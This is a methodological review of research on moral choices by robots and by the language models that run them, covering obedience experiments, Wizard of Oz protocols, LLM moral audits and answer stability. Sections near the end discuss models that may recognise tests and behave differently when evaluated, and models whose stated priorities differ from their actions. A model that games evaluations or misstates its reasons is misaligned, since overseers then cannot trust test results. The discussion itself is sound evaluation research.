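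Asking about remote control beforehand would suggest the idea to participants. It is better to tell a random half that an operator controls the robot and the other half that it acts alone, and compare their behaviour. Researchers also should not assume that everyone who knocks down a tower is indifferent to the robot. One participant wrote that next time they would knock the red one down first, to "see her mood while knocking down the others".

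### Robots that give the orders

Studies in which the robot is in charge are modeled on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram had participants give a learner what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. According to the British Psychological Society, 26 of 40 people in one version continued to the highest level. A team at SWPS University in Poland repeated the procedure with an actor as the learner and either a robot or a professor giving the orders. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of 20 people in each group pressed all ten shock buttons.

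The equal scores are weak evidence that robots and professors have equal authority. With 20 people per group, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Both groups also scored close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to appear. A better test would use a task that perhaps half the people would refuse to do for a professor.

It is also unclear whose orders people were following. They had come to a university study and may have assumed that the robot spoke for the psychologists running it. Researchers could check this by having a human experimenter say at the start that participants may stop whenever they like, and then having the robot tell them to go on. Some participants may also have doubted that the shocks were real. The team excluded anyone who might know Milgram's work, but people can doubt a shock machine without having heard of him,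 as the students in the mouse experiment did.

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, by Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba, used boredom in place of pain. Participants changed the extensions of image files by hand, in batches that grew from ten files to thousands. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a NAO robot with a childlike voice. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) gives the script the experimenter used when someone tried to quit. It began with "Please continue. We need more data" and escalated over four steps to "The experiment requires that you continue." If the person still insisted on quitting, the session ended. If they gave in and later tried to quit again, the script restarted from the first line.

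Eighty-six percent of people kept going for the full 80 minutes under the human, compared with 46% under the robot. In later experiments, reported in *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues again found that about half of participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor whether it seemed to act alone or by remote control had a detectable effect on obedience. Suspicion of a hidden operator is therefore less likely to explain much of the behaviour in this task, though the experiments may have missed a real effect.

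The 46% and the Polish 90% come from tasks too different to show that people would sooner hurt someone for a robot than be bored for one. Pressing ten buttons takes much less time than 80 minutes of renaming files, and participants who obey in the boring task give up their own time without harming anyone else. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) extended this line of work by also comparing how efficiently people worked under a human and a humanoid robot. Efficiency is worth measuring because people can resist by working slowly without quitting.

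Giving a robot more authority can also reduce its influence. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which a robot called Pepper helped 32 volunteers with tasks such as memorising a sequence. Pepper was less persuasive when the researchers presented it as the experimenter. Taking advice on a memory task differs from obeying an order to cause pain, so this does not contradict the Polish result. But introducing the robot as "the experimenter" in one study and "your partner" in another can change how participants respond to it.

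### Cheating a robot and agreeing with one

A live study can also tempt people to cheat instead of presenting them with a plea or an order. In *Can Robots Trust Us?*, Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) did this with a coin-toss game. The other player was a machine-like robot, a humanoid figure on a screen or a human confederate. Because large pupils can make a person seem more trustworthy, the researchers also varied pupil size, using special contact lenses for the confederates. In preliminary results, the 200 European participants were more honest towards the human than towards the artificial players, while the 75 Japanese participants cheated all three about equally.

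The European result has at least two explanations. People may care less about being honest with a machine, or they may think a machine loses nothing when they cheat. In the second case there is hardly any conflict of values, because the player's gain leaves nobody worse off. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) raise a similar problem with studies in which people withhold money from robots, since a participant may only want to appear rational. A researcher could have every player, human or robot, play for the same charity, so that cheating always leaves someone worse off.

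The choice of participants can also create suspicion. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) examines whether a robot's awareness of values affects how far people conform to it. The experimenters invited the 17 participants in person, and all were students and researchers who worked in the building where the experiment took place. Such participants are easy to recruit, but they may know how these robots work and want to help a colleague, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how care-home residents would behave.

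### The person behind the robot

Hidden operators, called *wizards*, ran the robots in most of these experiments. This Wizard of Oz set-up lets researchers study abilities that the robot lacks and makes sure that the plea comes at the right moment. But a wizard who can see a participant's worried face might unintentionally start the plea a second early or leave a longer pause after it.

Researchers need to control both what the wizard can make the robot do and what the wizard can perceive and react to. In *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, Riek (2012) reviewed 54 experiments published between 2001 and 2011. Of these, 90.7% restricted the robot's possible actions, but only 11% restricted what the wizard could recognise. Few reported training the wizard (5.4%) or measuring the wizard's mistakes (3.7%). Practice may have improved since, but readers of older studies usually cannot tell how consistently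 the robot behaved.

Briggs and Scheutz left the wizard little to decide. The robot's reply depended on how many times the participant had already ordered it to destroy the red tower, and a fixed rule covered people who turned to another tower and later came back. Oberlender and Erel ran the same sequence of gestures in every session, with ten-second pauses. They had first shown the gestures to 15 other people, who all understood them the same way. But in the Hungarian study, the experimenter operated the robot, answered questions and timed the hesitation with a phone. The team also had to drop some participants who switched the robot off before it could plead.

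A sensor on the button could start the plea automatically, and someone who does not know the participant's condition could time the hesitation from video. Letting a language model run the conversation would remove the wizard, but each participant would then hear different words. A report on a Wizard of Oz study should include at least the following:

- who the wizard was, and whether they knew the hypothesis and the participant's condition
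- what the wizard could see and hear
- the full script, with the rule for choosing each reply and for handling anything unexpected
- how the wizard trained, and how many errors and delays occurred
- how many sessions the researchers excluded, and why
- how many participants suspected a hidden operator, with the results both including and excluding them.

Interviewers should ask about suspicion before the debriefing, starting with an open question such as "What do you think this study was about?" If they start by asking whether someone was controlling the robot, many people will say they had thought so all along.

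### What a review board will allow

Before a study begins, an ethics board weighs its likely benefits against the risks to participants. This is harder when the study uses a cover story, because people cannot fully consent to something they do not know about. Boards can accept deception if the study would not work without it, the risk is small and participants learn the truth afterwards. Letting participants withdraw their data at that point gives them back some of the choice they lost by being deceived.

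According to Science in Poland, researchers may now repeat Milgram's procedure only up to 150 volts, and must look after participants' mental state afterwards. Milgram's scale went up to 450 volts, so the 90% of Polish participants who followed the robot "to the end" is not comparable with the 26 out of 40 who reached the end of Milgram's scale.

Pressing participants to continue is an ethical problem. They have the right to leave at any time, yet the Manitoba script told them it was essential to go on. Cormier and colleagues discuss these problems and propose initial guidelines for obedience studies with robots. A gentler protocol would record the first clear request to stop as the result and end the session there. It would measure when people want to stop, but not whether a robot can persuade them to continue.

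Violence against robots is hard to stage for other reasons. Bartneck and Keijsers note that advanced robots are expensive, that ethics boards may object, and that people tend to behave well when they know they are being watched. Researchers who order participants to smash a robot may end up measuring obedience. Some have therefore used milder acts, such as insulting a robot or cutting its power supply, while Bartneck and Keijsers had people judge films of abuse.

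Even a toy-sized robot can upset people when it sobs. Three participants in the third tower experiment expressed regret in their written answers, one because "it made the robot cry". Horstmann and colleagues found that people who liked the robot more felt more stress after the switch-off. A debriefing can explain that the robot felt nothing, but participants still know what they were willing to do when they thought it might feel something. Oberlender and Erel asked people to share a recent happy experience before the debriefing, which is kind and takes little effort. The board should also consider the wizard, who may find it unpleasant to put dozens of people through the same confrontation.

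The refused-medicine scenario could probably pass such a review. A participant would play an assistant in a mock care home, and a confederate would play the resident. The robot would bring a dummy tablet, the resident would refuse it and ask for secrecy, and the robot would turn to the participant and say, "He does not want the nurse to know. Should I tell her?" Nobody would be in danger. But participants who know that the resident is an actor only imagine the risk to his health, as they would in a survey. The conflict is real only if they believe he is ill, and then anyone who keeps the secret and fears that he will have a stroke feels real distress.

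A researcher could lower the stakes by replacing the risk of a stroke with an uncomfortable night. They could also warn participants that some parts of the session will be staged, without saying which. The warning makes the consent more honest but also makes people more suspicious. In a pilot study, the researcher could warn a random half of the participants and check whether they behave differently from the rest. If they do not, there is little reason to leave the warning out of the main study.

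## Testing the choices of robots and of the models that run them

The robots in the live studies mostly followed a script, and researchers recorded what people did. When the robot is the subject, a researcher can reset it and repeat the same situation hundreds of times, more than a human participant would tolerate. But a robot may leave someone without help because its software fails to select a plan or because of the order in which its instructions list the options, and either failure can look like a moral choice.

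### One robot and two others in danger

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), by Winfield, Blum and Liu, describes an early physical trial in which small wheeled robots moved around an arena with a danger zone that represented a hole in the ground. One was the ethical robot and the others stood in for people. The ethical robot repeatedly simulated its possible moves, predicted where each robot would end up and picked the move with the safest result. It could save another robot by driving into its path, which made the other robot turn away.

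The ethical robot reliably saved a single robot from the hole. Winfield and his colleagues then sent two robots towards the hole at once and ran the trial 33 times. The ethical robot saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 (42%).

The robot failed because it made each decision afresh, with no record of the last one, and a small change in the other robots' positions could change which one seemed better to save. It therefore turned back and forth until it was too late to save either. Someone who saw only the outcome might conclude that the robot preferred to save nobody, although its rules favoured saving either one. A rule to stick with the first choice would probably have prevented most of these failures.

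The trial tested whether the robot could carry out a decision in time, not how it chose between competing values, because the two robots in danger were identical. A written dilemma does not test whether a decision can be carried out, since a language model only has to name one of two residents in a text box, while a robot has to keep to its choice as it crosses the room.

### The ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the prediction of outcomes into a separate *ethical layer*, which checks what the robot's ordinary software is about to do. Suppose that software plans to deliver a package to room 221. The layer then works in four steps:

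1. It generates alternatives, including some that the ordinary software might not propose.
2. It predicts the outcome of each one by simulating the robot, the people nearby and their surroundings.
3. It evaluates each outcome against a set of ethical rules, and can forbid an action or force one. If opening the door would hit someone, it can go back to the first step and add a better alternative, such as warning the person first.
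4. It explains the choice in words that an untrained person can follow.

Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot a minimal version of an ethical layer, with rules based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell a robot to keep humans from harm, obey them and protect itself. A second humanoid robot played the human. In four experiments, the layer enabled the first robot to keep the second out of harm.

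A separate layer also makes failures easier to diagnose. It has access to the data behind each decision, so a researcher can check whether a bad outcome came from a wrong prediction or a bad rule. A record of that data would have made Winfield's earlier robot much harder to misread.

The refused tablet would be a harder case. The simulation in these experiments assumed that everyone moves along a simple, predictable path, which is enough to foresee that a person will walk into danger. To decide whether to tell the nurse, the robot would need to forecast how hard she would press the man and whether he would ever trust it again. It would also need a rule that gives some weight to breaking a confidence. Vanderelst and Winfield leave the choice of rules to others and study how to enforce them, so their experiments show whether a robot keeps to its rules. A language model's priorities are spread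 over billions of learned numbers, and researchers have to infer them from its choices.

### From nine reviews to nine stories

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Carmen Ng and Gjergji Kasneci of the Technical University of Munich put four language models in the role of a social robot. To choose realistic settings, they found 118 systematic reviews of social robotics and kept nine that covered several fields of use and together summarised 8,016 studies. They gave points to the most prominent fields in each review, with more weight for reviews that ranked the fields explicitly. They then merged the five highest-scoring fields into three and combined each with three trade-offs from the Moral Machine.

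| | Many or few | Young or old | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Therapy for three residents with dementia, or for one | Calming an autistic 10-year-old, or a grandparent with dementia | Rehabilitation for a CEO, or for a homeless patient |
| Education | Tutoring five failing students, or two | The only respirator for a student in their 20s, or one in their 70s | The last robotics kit for a prize-winning headmaster's child, or for an ordinary student |
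| Public services | Clearing a way out of a smoky hotel for three wheelchair users, or for one | Renewing benefits for an injured adult in their 20s, or for one in their 60s with a degenerative condition | The last rebooking for a celebrity, or for an ordinary traveller |

The 8,016 studies are evidence of where social robots work, but not of whether robots there face these choices, because the trade-offs came from a study of cars and Ng and Kasneci wrote the stories. They could ask a hotel manager, for example, whether any robot is likely to clear a corridor during a fire.

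Each combination of setting and trade-off also has only one story, which makes differences between settings hard to interpret. GPT-4o almost always favoured the lower-status person in care and the higher-status person in public services. Ng and Kasneci describe this as competing moral rules in different settings. But a homeless patient who misses rehabilitation seems much worse off than a traveller who arrives a day late, so the model may have followed one rule about need in both settings. Several stories for each combination would help separate these explanations.

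The prompt gives the robot its role, says that it can help only one side and describes what each side stands to lose. It then requires the answer A or B. Ng and Kasneci wrote every story in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for comparison with the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They also used four versions of the instructions:

- the story alone
- the story with a sentence placing the robot in the country and telling it to reflect local values
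- the same, with a request to think step by step
- the same again, with examples of how people in that country tend to decide.

Nine stories, four languages, four versions and four models make 576 combinations. Ng and Kasneci ran each one 100 times, which gave 57,600 decisions.

### Comparing the order of countries

They compared these decisions with country scores from the Moral Machine's website. The scores are each country's AMCE, rescaled so that the weakest preference gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. Japan scored 0.00 for sparing more people because its preference was the weakest, but its AMCE was 0.374, so Japanese users still spared the larger group in about 69% of such dilemmas.

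Such a score and a model's percentage are on different scales, so Ng and Kasneci compared only the order of the countries. They used *Kendall's tau*, which is based on every pair of countries. A pair is *concordant* if the country with the higher score also has the higher percentage, *discordant* if it has the lower one, and tied if the percentages are equal. The percentages in this example are invented.

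| Country | Moral Machine score for sparing more people | Model helped the larger group (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 100% |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 100% |
| China | 0.21 | 90% |
| Japan | 0.00 | 95% |

Four countries make six pairs. The United States and Mexico are tied. China and Japan are discordant, because China has the higher score but the lower percentage. The other four pairs are concordant, so

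tau = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs = (4 − 1) / 6 = 0.5

A tau of 1 means that the model's order matches the scores perfectly, and −1 means that it reverses them. Over all 864 pairs in the audit, there were 74 more concordant than discordant pairs, giving a tau of +0.086. The model's order therefore had almost no relationship to the scores.

Even this small positive value depends on one model and one version of the instructions. Mistral Large had a tau of +0.315, while the other three models averaged +0.009. The version with local examples had a tau of +0.319, while the other three versions averaged +0.008. Ng and Kasneci had written the examples to match each country's scores, so the improvement partly shows that models follow hints in their instructions. They doubt this explanation because the examples improved the answers about age and status but worsened those about numbers. However,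 they also say that models could be following the hints where they have no strong tendency of their own.

Tau can be near zero if the model puts the countries in a jumbled order or gives the same answer for all of them, since ties add nothing to the numerator. Both happened. In 52.4% of the combinations, the model made the same choice all 100 times, and GPT-4o mostly treated the four countries alike when it chose between many and few.

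The second pattern is not obviously a fault. In all four countries, Moral Machine users on average favoured the larger group, the young and people of higher status. A robot that followed the majority in each country would therefore choose the same side everywhere, and its tau would be zero. To match the scores, it would have to abandon the larger group more often in Japan than in the United States, in effect choosing at random, like the NAO robot that sampled from survey answers. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that a model can ignore cultural differences without choosing wrongly, but they still count identical answers as a failure to track those differences.

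Their claim about Western and Asian languages also depends on how they scored calibration. They report that models were calibrated nearly twice as often in English and Spanish (30.5% and 31.9% of combinations) as in Chinese and Japanese (18.8% and 17.3%). A country counted only if the model placed it in the right order relative to the others and chose the Moral Machine's favoured side at least half the time. If only the order counts, the figures become 39% for English, 40% for Spanish, 37% for Chinese and 44% for Japanese. China and Japan had the lowest scores on all three trade-offs, so a model that gets the order right will tend to give them the lowest percentages, which more easily fall below half. The audit shows that models with the right order chose against the majority view more often in Chinese and Japanese, but not that they were worse at ordering the countries in those languages.

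### What the audit leaves uncertain

The larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status were always option A, so a model that tends to pick A would seem to favour all three. Ng and Kasneci tested for this by subtracting 5 or 10 percentage points from every share of A answers, and tau hardly changed. That result was almost guaranteed, because subtracting the same number from every country's share leaves the countries in the same order, apart from new ties where shares reach zero. The check cannot detect a preference for A that is stronger in English than in Japanese, which could create a false difference between the countries. Position does not explain every answer, since the model always chose B in 64 of the 302 combinations where it gave the same answer every time. Swapping the options in half of the runs would have shown how much position mattered without requiring more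 runs.

The stakes are not always equal either, despite the statement in each prompt that they are. Toxic fumes may be more dangerous for a student in their 70s, while a student in their 20s would live longer with damaged lungs. The grandparent with dementia may wander around the house at night, and the child may be severely distressed for hours. Ng and Kasneci admit that some of the age stories have such physical differences. A model may choose to help the grandparent because of the risk of a fall, but the audit would record a preference for the old.

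The comparison also assumes that preferences about who should die carry over to preferences about who should get help first. Someone might spare a child over a pensioner in a fatal crash and still think that a care robot should comfort the pensioner first. Ng and Kasneci rely only on the order of countries, which they expect to be more stable than the percentages, but they say they cannot verify this. A survey that put the nine stories to a few hundred people in each country would be a better standard than millions of answers about car crashes.

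Two smaller problems make it unclear exactly what Ng and Kasneci tested. The version with only the story never mentions a country, so a Spanish prompt could come from Madrid or Mexico City. They also call one model DeepSeek R1 but list its identifier as "deepseek-chat", which at the time was the company's name for a different model, V3. If the identifier is right, the results for "R1" describe V3. Researchers should copy the exact version from the software's records, because a general name can point to a new model the following month.

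### Playing an android

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives models a longer role. It uses six chapters of *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 video game whose main characters are three androids. In one chapter, Todd orders his domestic android, Kara, to stay where she is while he threatens a young girl. The model sees screenshots and dialogue, keeps notes on what has happened, and chooses what the android does next. Its choices determine which scenes follow.

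At each decision, Li and colleagues asked the model many times, showing the options in every possible order equally often. They then chose the android's action at random, weighting each option by how often the model had picked it. The set of recordings is fixed, so every model that takes the same path through the story sees the same material. It contains 10,703 screenshots and covers 680 paths.

The *position effect* could be large. In the chapter with Todd, OpenAI's o3-mini took his gun 64.4% of the time when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second. A study that used only one order would have reported that o3-mini usually takes the gun or usually doesn't, depending on the order. This 25-point difference is more than twice the largest correction that Ng and Kasneci tried.

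Most models were less sensitive to order. Li and colleagues summarise this in a stability score from 0 to 1. All 12 models scored above 0.92, but a program that chose at random scored 0.902. Random choice has no real position effect, but the score also counts the small chance differences that always occur in small samples. The scale is therefore misleading unless the random program's result is reported with the models' results.

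Researchers can also avoid position effects by not listing the options. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents models with about 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese and lets them answer freely. Two other language models then match each reply to one or more of four prepared actions, so a reply that combines two actions can count as both. The matching can go wrong, so a person should check a sample of it. *D2VBench* also awards points for each prepared consideration that a reply covers, which probably favours models that write long answers.

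### Scores that depend on the authors

Three of the authors turned the game's choices into numbers by rating 63 options on three scales taken from Asimov's laws: harmlessness to humans, obedience and self-preservation. Each option got +1, 0 or −1 on each scale. Before discussing their differences, the raters agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that three colleagues applied the same rules in the same way, but other people might not accept those rules.

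In the paper's most important scene, the android Connor is helping the police stop rogue androids that threaten people. An inventor hands him a gun and offers crucial information if he shoots the inventor's android assistant. A model that shoots scores +1 for harmlessness, because the information may protect humans, and one that refuses to kill the helpless android scores −1. Someone who thinks androids might be able to suffer would reverse these scores, and so might someone who doubts that the inventor will keep his word.

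The scores also don't show the reasons for a model's choices. GLM-4.5V always moved to protect the girl from Todd, while GPT-4o mini did so only 9.7% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4o mini's low rate to a reluctance to disobey. But the explanation they reproduce from GPT-4o mini is that moving could make Todd more violent and that standing still would keep the girl safer. The two models' choices may therefore reflect the same aim but different predictions of what would happen. GPT-4.1 also protected the girl, but went on to take the gun and cause Todd's death, which lowered its harmlessness score.

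The random program is again a better standard than the middle of the scale. It scored only 0.431 for obedience, and five of the 12 models did better than that, although Li and colleagues stress that nearly all the models scored below 0.5. For harmlessness, the random program scored 0.589 and the best model 0.684, which is not far above chance. Comparing two models is harder still, because their choices lead them into different scenes, and a model that obeys Todd never faces some of the decisions that a disobedient one does.

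### From text to scene

Li and colleagues also wrote a short text version of the inventor's offer, without names or pictures. The table shows how often some of the models shot the assistant in each version.

| Model | Text only | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 87.3% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |

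Nine of the 12 models shot the assistant significantly less often in the game than in the text version. Li and colleagues used a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.1, but the same nine results are also significant at the usual 0.05. Six would remain significant after a strict correction for 12 tests. The other three models had shot the assistant less than 4% of the time in the text version, so they had almost no room to shoot less often in the game.

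The result concerns a single dilemma, so it does not mean that 75% of models would change their minds about other decisions. The game also adds more than pictures. Connor's human partner is visibly uncomfortable and urges him to leave, which a model could take as a reason not to shoot. When Li and colleagues added parts of the game to the text for o3, its rate of shooting fell from 87.3% to 64.2% with dialogue, 40.2% with images and 17.5% with both. In the full game, o3 also had its notes from earlier events, and it never shot. A written scenario could include the partner's reaction, so part of the gap comes from the story rather than the medium.

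The results also depended on how Li and colleagues presented the images. They usually combined 16 screenshots into one picture. When they showed Mistral Small 3.2 only the latest screenshot, its rate in the game scene rose from 39.0% to 93.2%. A robot's designers similarly choose how many camera frames the model receives, so a result from one arrangement may not hold for the same model in another robot.

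Changing the model's role had mixed effects. Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the model stated which option it preferred for an android, instead of acting as the android. The results changed significantly in 13 of 35 comparisons after statistical correction. In the text version, the share of Gemma 3 27B's answers that favoured shooting rose from 38.1% to 91.5%, while o3's share fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. As with people, no single adjustment converts one kind of answer into the other.

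### Whether the models already know the game

*Detroit: Become Human* is a popular game with many online guides, which the models may have learned from during training. A model could then refuse to shoot because it remembers how the scene turns out or what players say about it. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the characters' names. The rate of shooting rose by 13 points for GPT-4.1 in one condition and fell by 16 points for o3, while GPT-4o hardly changed. Because the changes had no common direction, they conclude that memory of the game does not seem to drive the models' decisions.

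This is weak evidence. Different models may have been trained on different texts about the game, so remembering it could lead them to different choices. Changing a few names also leaves the plot intact, and a scene in which an inventor offers information in exchange for shooting his android is easy to recognise. In the condition with images, the characters still looked as they do in the game. The check covered only three models and used the text version with added dialogue and pictures. It did not cover the full game, in which all three had refused every time.

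Writing new scenes with the same conflict would be more convincing. The visitor could be a repair robot and the inventor a landlord, and the robot would have to destroy a robot dog to get the information. Researchers could also ask each model, in a separate session, to identify the source of the original scene. If the models that name the game behave like those that do not, and both groups behave the same way in the new scenes, memory is a less likely explanation.

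### Newer models and robots that move

Both papers are more useful for their methods than for their findings about current behaviour. Ng and Kasneci ran their tests in April 2025. The newest model in Li and colleagues' study came out in August 2025, 15 months before they published their paper, and developers have since released several generations of successors.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although these too have successors. The models used tools to complete 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task contained a conflict between two values that the instructions did not mention. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring rules, and another language model scored everything the tested model did during each task.

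In a ranking of 14 everyday values, privacy came 12th or lower for every model. A model with these priorities might tell the nurse about the refused tablet, but this is only a guess to test, because the ranking comes from office-like tasks in which no resident asked for secrecy.

The model's scores also depended on the software that gives it tools and carries out its commands, which Dong and colleagues call the *harness*. When they changed only the harness, the score for a value varied by more than one point, on what appears to be a ten-point scale, in 74% of 93 comparisons. The same harness could raise a score for one model and lower it for another. A care home that wants to know how its robot will behave therefore has to test the model and harness together, and test again after an update to either.

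None of these experiments involved a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements. A robot run by such a model doesn't answer A or B, so the researcher has to define before the trial which movements count as which choice. Winfield and his colleagues could do this by checking who had reached the hole. In the tablet case, sending the nurse a message is easy to recognise, but a robot that rolls towards the corridor might be fetching her or going to charge its battery.

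Researchers should first check that the robot can do each task when no values conflict. If it cannot find the nurse on an ordinary errand, its failure to find her after a refusal is not evidence of how it weighs privacy. Physical position can also affect the robot's choice. If two residents call for help at once, the robot may go to the one on its right because the target was usually there in its training examples. Researchers can swap the residents' places in half of the trials, as Li and colleagues changed the order of options.

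### Models that recognise a test

People in the live studies sometimes suspected that the robot's plea was part of the experiment, and models can similarly recognize a scenario as a test. The prompts in Ng and Kasneci's audit make this easy. Nobody else is available, the robot cannot divide its time, both sides will suffer about equally, and a heading announces a forced choice. Few texts other than ethics tests have all these features. Li and colleagues begin their text version by telling the model that it is making decisions "in a real situation", but this statement is weak evidence that the situation is real.

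In their main scene, the inventor is also testing whether Connor can feel empathy. Mistral Small 3.2 mentioned this test in one explanation for not shooting. A model's choice to spare the assistant may therefore be aimed at passing the inventor's test, the researchers' test or neither.

Whether a model recognizes a test matters most when a newer model seems to behave better. Suppose a care robot's new model keeps residents' secrets more often in tests than the old one did, but also remarks more often that it is being tested. The new model may be more discreet, or it may keep more secrets only because it is better at spotting tests.

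Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test, but a model may recognise one without saying so. Comparing the runs that mention a test with those that do not is also unreliable, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A better method is to tell the model in a random half of the runs that the situation is an exercise, and say nothing about it in the other half. If the choices differ between the halves, the model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks the stakes are real. If they do not, the model may have recognised the test in both halves, so the scenario still has to look like ordinary work. Dong and colleagues hide the conflict inside a practical task, which is probably the best approach available. For example, someone could refuse a tablet from a care robot in the middle of 40 routine deliveries.

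### Models that say one thing and do another

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares three kinds of statement from six language models. Each model read about someone who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a close relative. The model had to say whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it and whether the model itself would report it.

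The models nearly always answered that reporting is right, even when the culprit was family. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. When asked "Do you report it?", the models gave answers closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions about people. No model had a way to report anything, so this agreement between two sets of answers doesn't show that models act on their principles.

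Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the models often showed different priorities in the two formats. A designer who chose a model for its answers to a questionnaire could therefore end up with a robot that behaves quite differently from what those answers suggested.

A model's explanations may not fully show why it chose as it did. In another scene from the game, a violent man attacks the android Markus, whose owner has ordered him not to defend himself. The model o3-mini chose to push the attacker 51.7% of the time and gave a sensible-sounding argument for whichever option it picked. If the choice is close to a coin toss, the argument cannot be the full reason for it. Such a model would also be a poor fit for a robot that decides afresh every second, because the robot might set off to tell the nurse, turn back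 and set off again, much as Winfield's robot went back and forth between the two in danger.

A researcher could compare words and actions in the refused-tablet case by putting the robot's complete software into a simulated care home, where it can send messages and write on the chart. The man refuses the tablet and asks for secrecy, and the simulation records whether the software messages the nurse. The researcher also asks the same software what a robot should do and what it would do itself, using separate sessions so that an earlier answer can't affect a later action. If the software says a robot should keep the secret but messages the nurse in the simulation, the care home should plan for the robot to tell the nurse.

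## Whether the same answer comes back and how much data is enough

A researcher can give a robot's software the same scenario a hundred times and count how often its choice changes. Most surveys ask people each question only once, so the researcher cannot tell whether they would give the same answer a few days later. Most studies also use only a few scenarios, and people might have answered quite differently if given other scenarios about the same conflict.

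### Ten sessions with the same kidney patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their answers. Participants repeatedly chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the first study, the patients could differ in child dependents, past drinking, serious crimes and the years of life they would gain. The second study kept the years of life and added elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Each participant could complete ten sessions of 60 scenarios over two weeks.

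The same six scenarios appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. Three were meant to be easy and three controversial. In one controversial scenario, patient A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, while patient B would gain ten more years of life. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognise.

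The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82, but the analysis included only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. *Response stability* was the share of a person's answers to a given scenario that matched their more frequent choice. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten was 80% stable on that scenario.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Times each scenario appeared | up to 10 | up to 20 |
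| Average stability, easy scenarios | 99.0 to 99.5% | 99.0 to 99.6% |
| Average stability, scenarios meant to be controversial | 89.7 to 95.3% | 85.8 to 87.9% |
| Average score of someone guessing | 62% | 59% |

Only one of the first study's "controversial" scenarios really divided people, and its stability was 89.7%. In the four scenarios that did divide people, 10% to 14% of answers went against the person's own usual choice, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Individuals' stability on the controversial scenarios ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six.

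### What a stability score means

Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will usually score more than 50%, because whichever patient comes up more often counts as their usual choice. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences. Of these, 252 split 5 to 5, 420 split 6 to 4, 240 split 7 to 3, 90 split 8 to 2, 20 split 9 to 1 and 2 split 10 to 0. The average size of the larger side is

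(252 × 5 + 420 × 6 + 240 × 7 + 90 × 8 + 20 × 9 + 2 × 10) / 1,024 = 6.23

so a guesser scores about 62% on average. The figure falls to 59% with 20 repeats and rises to 75% with only two. Scores from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not directly comparable. A score of 86% in the second study is about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect consistency.

If someone chose patient A nine times and patient B once, their instability is 10%, but 9 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers differ, which is 20%.

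Instability can distort a survey's totals. Suppose 80% of people usually want the robot to tell the nurse, and everyone goes against their usual view 10% of the time. The survey will then show 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% in favor of telling the nurse. A true difference of 20 points between two versions of the scenario would shrink to 16. A single answer would also misclassify one person in ten. Asking three times and taking the majority would reduce this to about 3%, if the lapses are independent. Repeating the question won't help classify people who are evenly torn, because they have no usual view.

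### Haste and close calls

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. Stability was about the same when Boerstler and colleagues looked only at slower answers. In the second study, people also saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so not many of the changes were slips that they noticed.

Unstable answers were, if anything, slower. In the second study's controversial scenarios, people took a median of eight seconds when they went against their usual choice and six when they followed it. Boerstler and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis that compared individual answers, so a few slow, undecided people could have produced much of the difference. But in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues also found a modest link between slower answers and instability among 404 people.

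The better explanation is that people waver when the choice is close. To measure closeness, Boerstler and colleagues used a *Bradley-Terry model*, which estimates how much weight a person gives each feature and adds the weights into a priority score for each patient. Patient A's score minus patient B's is the *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the person will choose A. The model predicts that the person will choose A 88% of the time if A scores 2 points higher, but only 55% of the time if A scores 0.2 points higher. In the second study's controversial scenarios, people's answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

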